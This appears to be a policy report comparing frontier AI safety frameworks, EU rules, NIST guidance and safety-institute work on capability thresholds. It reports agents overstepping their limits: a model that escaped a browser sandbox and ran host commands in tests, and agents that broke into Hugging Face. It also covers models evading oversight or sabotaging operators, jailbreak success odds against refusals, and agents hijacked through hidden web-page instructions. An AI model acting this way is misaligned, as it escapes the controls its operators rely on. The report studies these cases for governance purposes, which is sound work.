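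The European Commission's analysis of risk responsibilities suggests how lawyers might interpret "state of the art". It interprets the Code through the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. Interpreting "state of the art" by the rule's purpose would probably favour a new test that detects hidden abilities over an older one that most companies still use.

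Samwald and colleagues accept that signatories to the Code may rely on international standards to the extent that these cover the same provisions. A Model Report must describe how far a company's security measures align with relevant international standards or other guidance. The glossary also mentions technical standards for model evaluation as one way to show that others can reproduce a result. SC 42's planned standard on testing text-to-text systems might serve this purpose.

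A consensus standard usually records what many experts already accept, which is closer to the Code's idea of best practice. If the Commission asked only for the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, as it did for high-risk systems, a developer of general-purpose models might meet the harmonised standard with tests that are out of date under the Code. A standard could still set a reliable minimum, particularly for reporting and the statistical quality of tests, where methods change more slowly.

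### Criticisms and replies

The most serious criticism is that companies choose their own risk limits. CSET replies that they must do so in advance, which prevents them from adjusting the limits just before a release. This constrains companies only partly, because a company can update its framework between models. It would have to explain the change in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The AI Office could then object, but the Code sets no numerical limit for it to cite.

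Meta's objection that the Code goes beyond the Act is weaker because the Code is voluntary, and a company can comply with the Act in another way. The objection still has some force if companies that do so face closer scrutiny and less certainty about what the Commission will accept. UGGC Avocats, by contrast, calls it somewhat regrettable that the Code is voluntary.

The chairs drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that the Act's compute threshold may cover hundreds of models within a few years. A small company with an unremarkable model would then face rules meant for the most advanced laboratories. The Code allows simplified compliance for smaller companies, and the Commission can raise the threshold or make it easier to contest. The chairs also wanted the Code reviewed about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Between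 reviews, guidance from the AI Office can clarify the existing text but cannot easily add a missing duty.

The chairs were also worried about staffing. They supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and recommended much higher pay for technical specialists. Staffing matters more under this Code than under a standard with fixed limits, because someone at the AI Office has to understand a biological trial well enough to tell Birch that its threshold is too high.

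## Developers' frontier safety frameworks

The EU Code requires developers to set their own risk tiers but gives no figures for them. Some developers have been setting such tiers since 2023 in their frontier safety frameworks, which contain much of the detail on dangerous capabilities that formal standards lack.

### How a framework works

A developer first names the risk domains it will watch, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. In each domain, it sets a capability threshold and tests its models against that threshold, normally before release and often during training. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue.

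Models can improve between tests, so Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also provides for "alert thresholds" set below its actual risk thresholds. Birch, one of the two invented companies, treats the risk as unacceptable once 50% of novices using its model succeed. If that rate could double before the next full test, Birch would need an alert at 25%. Its model scored 24%, well below the limit but only one percentage point below the alert.

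The decision to continue depends on a second limit, which applies to the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Developers describe this limit much more loosely than the first. OpenAI, for example, asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

### From the first policies to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024.

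At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks that define thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and no body enforces them. By spring 2025, 12 developers had published a framework, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They included Cohere, G42, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI as well as the largest laboratories.

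METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of these policies. All 12 explain how the company will update its policy, but only eight include conditions for halting development.

Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's is version 3.1, from April 2026. OpenAI's framework is version 2, from April 2025, though the company announced in August 2026 that it would extend the document.

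### Biological weapons in three frameworks

The table paraphrases the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Significant help for people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | "High": meaningful help for novices with a basic relevant background to make known threats | "Tracked": help for actors with low to medium resources that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm |
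| Upper threshold | Replaces scarce world-leading specialists for a well-funded team developing a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | "Critical": enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a dangerous agent without human help | "Critical": help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Baseline | Best AI models of 2023 (stated for the upper threshold) | Tools available in 2021 (stated for the lower threshold) | A world without generative AI |
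| Weapons | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds are nearly interchangeable. Both concern people with some technical training, and neither requires the weapon to be new. Their upper thresholds both concern new weapons, but OpenAI's also includes a model that can run the whole production process by itself.

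Google DeepMind instead separates its two levels by the scale of harm and assumes the same attacker in both. A model might help trained virologists design a new pathogen but add little for anyone else. Such a model could cross the upper thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI without reaching either of Google DeepMind's, unless Google DeepMind counts a team with millions of dollars as medium-resourced. Google DeepMind's critical level also refers to expected harm, which depends partly on how many people attempt an attack, and Alder and Birch could only guess at that number.

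The baselines can change the outcome of an identical test. In Alder's trial, 24% of novices with the model succeeded, compared with 10% who had only the internet. Suppose a third group uses a good chatbot from 2023 and 15% succeed:

24 ÷ 10 = 2.4 times the internet-only rate

24 ÷ 15 = 1.6 times the rate with a 2023 chatbot

If a developer set its limit at a doubling, the model would be over the limit on the first comparison and under it on the second. None of the three frameworks gives such a figure. The terms "significant", "meaningful" and "uplift" all leave the size of the effect to the company's judgement, so if two developers both say their models are below the biological threshold, that doesn't show the models are equally safe. To compare the models, an outsider would need the design of each trial and the reasoning behind each verdict.

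The consequences of reaching each threshold also differ. At its lower threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections, known as ASL-3, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests, vetting of trusted users and rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards. At its upper threshold, it promises protections at least as strong for a wider set of uses. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model that reaches its High threshold, and at Critical it calls for a halt to further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

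Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before most external releases of a model at its critical level. It recommends security slightly above the second of five levels defined by RAND, a US research institute. Anthropic says developers would probably need roughly RAND's fourth level for models that can help develop new weapons, but this is a recommendation to the whole industry, not part of its own plan.

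### Which other risks the frameworks cover

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No threshold | High and Critical | One critical level |
| Loss of control | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Tiers in a separate document | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Tiers in a separate document | One exploratory critical level |
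| Automated AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Two critical levels |

Anthropic's loss-of-control threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, have access to sensitive assets, and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Google DeepMind's threshold applies once a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Both thresholds include models that work against their operators, a case that ISO/IEC's definition of an out of control state covers poorly.

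Automated AI research appears in all three frameworks, although it is not one of the EU Code's four specified risks. The concern is that AI which improves AI could make every other danger arrive faster than people can respond. Anthropic counts its threshold as met if its models could replace all its research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI research plausibly doubles the rate of progress. Its example is a field whose effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year. Doubling the rate means two years' growth in one:

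9 × 9 = 81

One part of OpenAI's Critical level is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no figure. If AI tripled the pace of research, it would meet Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's, but not this part of OpenAI's Critical level.

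Developers have changed which risk domains their frameworks cover. OpenAI's 2023 framework included persuasion, but the 2025 version dropped it because OpenAI judged that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument entirely unconvincing. He accepted that persuasion often calls for a society-wide response, but denied that this excuses OpenAI. Google DeepMind's framework originally covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The company added manipulation in September 2025.

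In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk tiers for all four of the EU Code's specified risks, including manipulation. Its stated purpose is to align with the Code and with a Californian law (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had removed manipulation from its own framework a year earlier, and probably covers it again because of the Code.

### The Frontier Model Forum's account of common practice

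The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) is the industry's main attempt to describe what the frameworks share. It is part of a series of technical reports that began in April 2025 with one on testing models for dangerous capabilities. The frameworks of all the Forum's members (then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) covered at least two of three domains: mass-casualty weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour.

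The Forum suggests that a risk belongs in a framework if AI significantly increases it, the harm would be severe and large in scale, there is a credible way it could happen, and it could be sudden or irreversible. For scale, it cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. These criteria explain why the frameworks leave out bias and privacy, but it is unclear whether manipulation meets them, because its harm may be gradual.

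The members disagree most about the baseline for acceptable risk. A fixed baseline is clear, but a careful company may fall behind if its competitors ignore it. A baseline that moves with the market avoids this problem but lets risk grow through small increases. The Forum found that members mostly took competitors into account in some way. OpenAI could relax its requirements if a rival had released a comparable system without comparable protections, provided that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI said so publicly.

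The report is a survey and places no obligations on members. It gives the companies a shared vocabulary and acknowledges that the public, as well as developers, should help decide what level of risk is acceptable. But it describes common ground among six companies, and no regulators or outside experts had to agree to it.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

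OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for its latest models intended for release in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

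OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level. In expert-led tests, Astra had taken over a hardened browser, escaped the browser's sandbox and run commands on the host computer. OpenAI also concluded in the post that its safeguards were sufficient for release, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

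One of those safeguards is the model's own refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make 20 independent attempts of the same quality, the chance that at least one got past the refusals would be:

1 − 0.915^20 ≈ 0.83

OpenAI therefore relies on further layers, including classifiers and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts.

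The episode shows that a threshold written in advance can lead a company to delay valuable work. It is less clear how much of the delay the threshold caused, because OpenAI also attributed the slowdown to the July attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. OpenAI had not rated any earlier model above High, so its agents did serious damage before any model reached the level that requires the framework's strictest precautions.

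The 2025 framework also did not specify the safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI worked them out while Astra's release was on hold, then judged for itself that Astra met them. Only 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI decided that the model was safe enough to release.

OpenAI remained cautious after Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, it described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release, training without live internet access, and its decision to hold back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Most of these measures go beyond a cyber threshold, which supports OpenAI's view that its framework had become too narrow.

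### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's unconditional commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot carry out the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

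The current version still contains two commitments to delay. One applies only while Anthropic has a clear lead. The other applies if all relevant competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe, in which case Anthropic will match them before proceeding. Neither covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the change.

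Both commitments also apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help a team develop a new biological weapon but could not automate AI research would trigger neither commitment. Anthropic would still have to provide the protections in its plan, and it has said since April that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

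In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the threats, the safeguards and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must get an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one success, an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters, which the company completed in October 2026, almost three months early.

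Commentators disagree about the rewrite. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* favors honesty about such limits over promises that a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, cited the lost pledge as one of several signs that Anthropic was departing from its principles. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by citing sacrifices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model.

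The honesty argument is valid but incomplete. A pledge that a company expects to break misleads the public, but Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, promising not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds. It also signed the EU Code, which lets a company proceed only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Part of the old pledge therefore still applies in Europe, under a text that Anthropic cannot amend, though the company still sets the criteria for acceptable risk.

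In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework. If that part was the automated research threshold, the framework's commitments on delay and outside review could now apply.

### Rules that developers can rewrite

The main objection to the frameworks is that a company can change a rule when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. On 14 May 2025 it changed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it activated the standard for a new model. Anthropic argued that these insiders had little effect on the risks in question. That may be true, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders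 to tell whether Anthropic was correcting the standard or making it easier to meet.

Developers can reply that the technology requires frameworks to be revised quickly, and their history partly supports this. Anthropic's first policy called for a full assessment every three months, but the company later extended the interval to six because staff were rushing through tests instead of improving them. It also stopped treating an early form of autonomous replication as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, after concluding that the danger began at a higher level. Some revisions made the rules stricter. Google DeepMind's latest version added its tracked levels, and Anthropic gave the trust that oversees its mission the power to request outside reviews. A formal standard that included the 2023 tests might only now be reaching publication.

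This reply works well for tests, which become outdated quickly, but less well for what a company should do about the results. A company can learn that its virology exam was too easy without learning whether it should stop when a model passes a harder one. Anthropic removed its pledge because of its view of its competitors, not because of a discovery about testing.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its automated research threshold is not met if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress constant. The company reasons that a steady trend doesn't signal runaway improvement. The clarification also means that a model could do much of the research without meeting that part of the threshold.

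No outsider has to approve such changes. Anthropic's board approves them after consulting the trust, and publishes a record of what changed. Google DeepMind leaves approval to internal governance bodies. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, criticises the framework's thin governance section and limited external accountability. It can even be hard to verify that the responsible team exists. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denies disbanding the team.

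Anthropic concedes much of the objection in its own policy. It says third parties would probably be best placed to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are adequate. It suggests that auditors and standards-setting organisations could review the arguments voluntarily until governments take on that role.

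## Guidance from government AI safety institutes

Several governments already have bodies that do part of the review work Anthropic expects governments to take on. An AI safety institute is a state organisation whose own technical staff test advanced models and publish advice on testing them. By August 2024 the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore and Canada each had one, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024).

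The UK AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI". "SI" in the title of a recent US document therefore means AI in general.

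### What an institute can do that a committee cannot

Government institutes differ from standards committees mainly in their access to models and classified information. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, and its agreements support testing in classified settings. SC 42 has no models to test, and a committee with experts from dozens of countries could hardly discuss classified details of a weapons test, whereas an institute can run the test in private and publish only the method.

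An AI safety institute can publish guidance without an international vote. The US AI Safety Institute published its first guidance on misuse about nine months after a presidential order called for it, whereas ISO/IEC rules allow 36 months to develop a standard. The institute's guidance is free, while most ISO standards must be bought.

The guidance is voluntary, but it can gain legal weight. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* cites the example of NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US procurement rules require contractors to apply. Guidance on testing models could become binding in the same way if the government wrote it into contracts. In Europe, the AI Office could treat an institute's method as evidence of the state of the art under the Code of Practice. Neither would happen automatically, and a new government can drop national guidance much more easily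 than it can withdraw an international standard.

### NIST AI 800-1 on misuse

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for guidance on "dual-use foundation models", according to the Federal Register's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document*. The order used the term for large models that could seriously endanger security, for example by helping people make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. The U.S. AI Safety Institute released a first draft of NIST AI 800-1 in July 2024 and a second, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the following January.

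The second draft is mainly for the company that first trains a model, according to TrustThink's summary, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The draft covers threat modelling, evaluation, release, monitoring and disclosure. Two appendices apply the advice to chemical and biological misuse and to cyberattacks. Loss of control is largely outside its scope, because misuse involves a person who intends or at least causes the harm.

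This is far more specific than ISO/IEC 23894, but it still leaves the limit on acceptable risk to the developer.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out, but the institute still took comments until 15 March. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no later step, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version of the document, which is the most detailed US government text on the misuse of general-purpose models.

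### Later US guidance on evaluation

NIST's work in 2026 has concentrated on measurement methods. In January CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes the draft's advice on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST cautions that benchmarks work best for structured tasks with answers that a computer can check, and less well when people are part of the test. The hardest question about biological misuse is how much a model helps a novice, and testing that involves people.

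NIST AI 800-3, published in February, deals with statistics. As Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, explains, it separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose the model from Alder, one of the two invented companies, answers 60 of 100 virology questions correctly and gives the same answers on every run. Its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 60%. If the questions are a random sample of a much larger population, the margin of error for the wider figure is:

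1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.096

The wider figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. If Alder had set its limit at 65%, it could report a result below the limit and still not know whether the model had exceeded it. A standard with a numerical threshold would have to specify which of the two measures counts.

On 24 November 2026, NIST published a draft that deals directly with novices, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, which the invented trials at Alder and Birch measured. Real developers use different baselines, so agreement on the comparison group alone would make their results much easier to compare.

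Other NIST work uses similar vocabulary but covers a different subject. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning. This classification helps developers protect a model, but it does not test what the model could do for an attacker.

### Guidance on agents that exceed their task

On 16 October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Of the US texts, this one comes closest to addressing loss of control.

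National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the agencies' central definition, under which an "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. Unlike ISO/IEC's out of control state, this definition clearly includes an agent that could still obey a stop command but has gone beyond its task. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming such an incident.

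The definition excludes agents that outsiders have hijacked. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the agencies count the action as instructed. This distinction is clear in principle, but investigators may need days to find out whether an agent was following hidden instructions, and the operator has to contain the agent in the meantime.

Several of the practices match the precautions that were missing from the formal texts in the Hugging Face case. Under these practices, developers should assess the risks before a training run or evaluation begins, restrict agents to an approved list of network addresses, build ways to terminate agents quickly, and expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. A company could adopt all ten practices without setting a capability threshold, because they concern agents' behavior rather than their capabilities.

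MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

### The UK institute and the international network

The UK institute has influenced practice mainly through its tests and tools. In February 2024 it described four methods: automated question sets, red teaming by specialists, trials that measure human uplift, and tasks for AI agents. It uses them to study subjects including chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, and autonomous AI systems. In May 2024 it released Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations, so that other testers could repeat its work.

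The institute published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse a year after describing its methods. Under these principles, a developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, then describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans further checks after release, and justifies its conclusion that all this is enough. The developer still chooses the requirement. The institute is not a regulator, does not certify models as safe, and cannot stop a release.

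National institutes also test models together. Their international network, launched in November 2024, began with an exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that covered general academic knowledge, hallucination and performance in several languages. Its third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber capability. The main aim was to compare testing methods rather than judge the models.

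Small choices of method can decide a result. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. One institute gives it a single attempt and records 20%. Another allows five independent attempts and counts any success:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

Both results are correct, but only the second laboratory's would cross a 50% threshold. Joint exercises expose such differences before anyone writes a threshold into a standard. In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes this work fairly well.

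Official texts elsewhere also cover frontier risks. A Chinese national standards committee for cybersecurity issued the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework covers weapons knowledge, cyberattacks, manipulation of opinion and loss of human control, but it sets no capability level at which a developer must stop. China does set numerical pass rates for the tests that public generative AI services take before registration, but these mostly concern forbidden content. In Singapore, a 2023 catalogue of language-model tests from IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation has a category for "extreme risks", including dangerous capabilities. The catalogue is a guide to available tests and sets no pass mark.

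### Zero drafts

NIST is also trying to get its work into formal standards sooner. In March 2025 it announced a pilot for "zero drafts", which are texts written before a standards committee starts a project. NIST argued that AI standards take too long and that many people with relevant knowledge never take part in writing them. Anyone can send comments by email, without being appointed by a national body.

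NIST first consults on topics, then publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it. It submits the result to a standards body, which can change or reject it. According to Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, NIST chose two of the four topics it initially offered: documentation of models and datasets, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

NIST published its *Outline* for the TEVV draft on 29 July 2025. It plans to send the finished text to INCITS/AI, the US committee that could propose it to SC 42. After that, NIST expects to have no more influence than any other contributor to a national body.

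The outline is mostly about concepts. Evaluation is the general term for finding out how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are types of evaluation, and validation is possible only when the evaluator knows how people will use the system. Testing is evaluation by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. By these definitions, a developer that doesn't know how customers will use its frontier model cannot fully validate it, and a red team that changes its approach as it learns is evaluating the model but arguably not testing it.

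NIST kept specific methods out of the main text because it thought the field was changing too fast to standardise them. It planned to summarise current methods in an appendix.

### The Frontier Model Forum's comments

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, answered on 12 September 2025 that the most capable models needed their own guidance. It contrasted them with a classifier that detects pneumonia in X-rays. The classifier's inputs, outputs and likely errors are well understood, so its developer can list what to test. Nobody can list the tests in advance for a general-purpose model, which may turn out to have dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity.

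The Forum therefore asked for a separate appendix based on practices from developers' safety frameworks, and supported sending the result to SC 42. It also wanted NIST to:

- separate tests of a model from tests of the finished system, which usually has extra safeguards;
- involve specialists with laboratory experience in biological evaluations;
- explain how to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools.

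The request for an appendix is well argued, and it weakens the idea that frontier developers want to keep their practices out of international standards. These developers also have an interest in the outcome, since the Forum recommended its own reports as source material. The Forum's advice to compare a model with "other available applications" would bring back the problem of a baseline that rises with each release.

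Progress since then has been slow. NIST's project page, updated on 30 July 2026, still listed the TEVV text as a "draft outline" a year after the outline came out. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) announced the first full zero draft the next day. In August NIST released another text on evaluation, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), but as a draft in its own series rather than as a zero draft. By that summer, neither the Forum's appendix nor any other frontier guidance had reached SC 42 through the pilot.

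### How the institutes' work answers the four questions

| Text or activity | Covers developers of general-purpose models? | Names a frontier hazard? | Threshold or test? | Action at a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | Yes | Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Developer sets the limit | Recommends managing the risk before release |
| NIST AI 800-2 and 800-3 | Yes, when they use benchmarks | Not among their main subjects | Methods for benchmarks and statistics | Not among their main subjects |
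| NIST's uplift draft | Yes, when they run uplift studies | Uplift in general, in its title | Practices for measuring uplift | Voluntary practices |
| US practices for agent incidents | Yes | Loss of control | Defines an incident but no capability level | Recommends containment and shutdown after an incident |
| UK institute's methods | Yes | Weapons, cyber and loss of control | Tests, with no general pass mark | Institute can only advise |
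| Network's joint tests | Members test developers' models | Cyber, in the third exercise | Shared tests | None |
| TEVV outline | Yes, as part of AI in general | General framework | Helps organisations to choose methods | Organisations set their own requirements |

Guidance from the institutes covers more hazards than the formal standards do and describes how to test for them in much more detail. No institute has published a general limit on acceptable risk.

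### What became of the 2024 proposals

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* made the case for a much larger role. It argued that institutes combine technical knowledge with the standing of a government body, already cooperate across borders, and can bring together industry and researchers at home. SC 42's national members mostly lack deep AI expertise, so they depend on outsiders for it, and companies may capture the process. The paper proposed three groups that could write standards and rated each of them:

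| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (the EU and ten allied countries) | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, possibly with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

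The ratings are judgements unsupported by data, but the paper was right that the first group would need new mandates and more staff. The group's members have since compared tests but have not adopted common safety thresholds. No joint US-Chinese standard on incident response is public, although the US has written its own practices.

The third proposal has advanced furthest. Zero drafts let a government agency bring technical work to SC 42 through its country's national member, much as the paper suggested. In February 2026 CAISI also began an initiative on AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, it will promote industry-led standards and US leadership in international bodies. Singapore's government agencies have championed SC 42's project on testing text-to-text systems.

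The change of mandate affects who the institutes speak for in these committees. The paper called for them to represent the public interest and guard against capture by industry, but Edwards describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact within the US government. In that role, CAISI can still bring independent measurements to a standards committee, but it is a less obvious counterweight to the companies whose models it tests.

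## Whether disagreement explains the gap

Formal standards may contain so little on frontier risk because members of the standards bodies cannot agree on it. If so, there should be evidence of their disputes, such as rejected proposals, recorded objections, or drafts from which frontier-risk content was removed after a ballot.

### Objections in SC 42's resolutions

SC 42 approves projects and timetables at plenary meetings, and notes in its resolutions which national bodies objected or abstained. Its resolutions from both 2024 plenaries are public. For the April meeting in Seoul, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 34 decisions and one objection. The United States opposed a second ballot on guidance for "lightweight" AI systems, which need few resources to run. In Versailles that October, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 passed another 34 resolutions, nine of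 them over objections:

| Decision in October 2024 | Who objected |
|---|---|
| Ballot on the quality of generative AI output data | Australia, Germany, UK, US |
| Ballot on assessing the reliability of AI systems | Australia, UK, US |
| Ballot on a framework for describing machine learning models | UK, US |
| Ballot on a template for documenting ethical implications | Germany, UK |
| Ballot on de-identifying training data | US |
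| Technical Report on data profiles | France |
| Extra time for a taxonomy of AI methods | UK |
| New timetable for AI quality models | UK |
| New timetable for a report on AI in health informatics | Japan |

None of these decisions concerns weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or manipulation. The most contested one concerns generative AI, but its subject is data quality. The resolutions record no reasons for the objections, which may have had little to do with the subject matter. In April 2024, for example, SC 42 opposed a proposal from the software engineering committee on testing machine learning because the two committees were already writing a similar text together.

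The objections also did not stop the most contested projects. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists the projects on output quality, reliability and the ethics template as part of SC 42's work in October 2025. SC 42 requested a second ballot on the lightweight AI project, which suggests that the first one failed or was inconclusive. The committee later put efficient training outside the project's scope, and by 2025 the project was on the work programme.

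The public record contains no comparable setback for a proposal on frontier risk, such as a failed ballot or a recorded objection. However, the 2024 resolutions would not show a dispute inside a working group or at a later plenary.

### A proposal that named the hazards and passed

China's 2024 proposal on generative AI risks, now TS 25568, is the closest thing to a direct test of the claim. It named all four kinds of frontier risk, and SC 42's members approved the project, which required a two-thirds majority. The vote count is not public, but any opposition to including these risks was evidently too weak to block the project.

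The members may still have been voting for general work on generative AI, intending to drop catastrophic risks from it later. The published text will be better evidence than the vote. If it no longer includes the objective on catastrophic threats, some members may have opposed the objective or the editors may have found it too vague, and only the ballot comments could show which.

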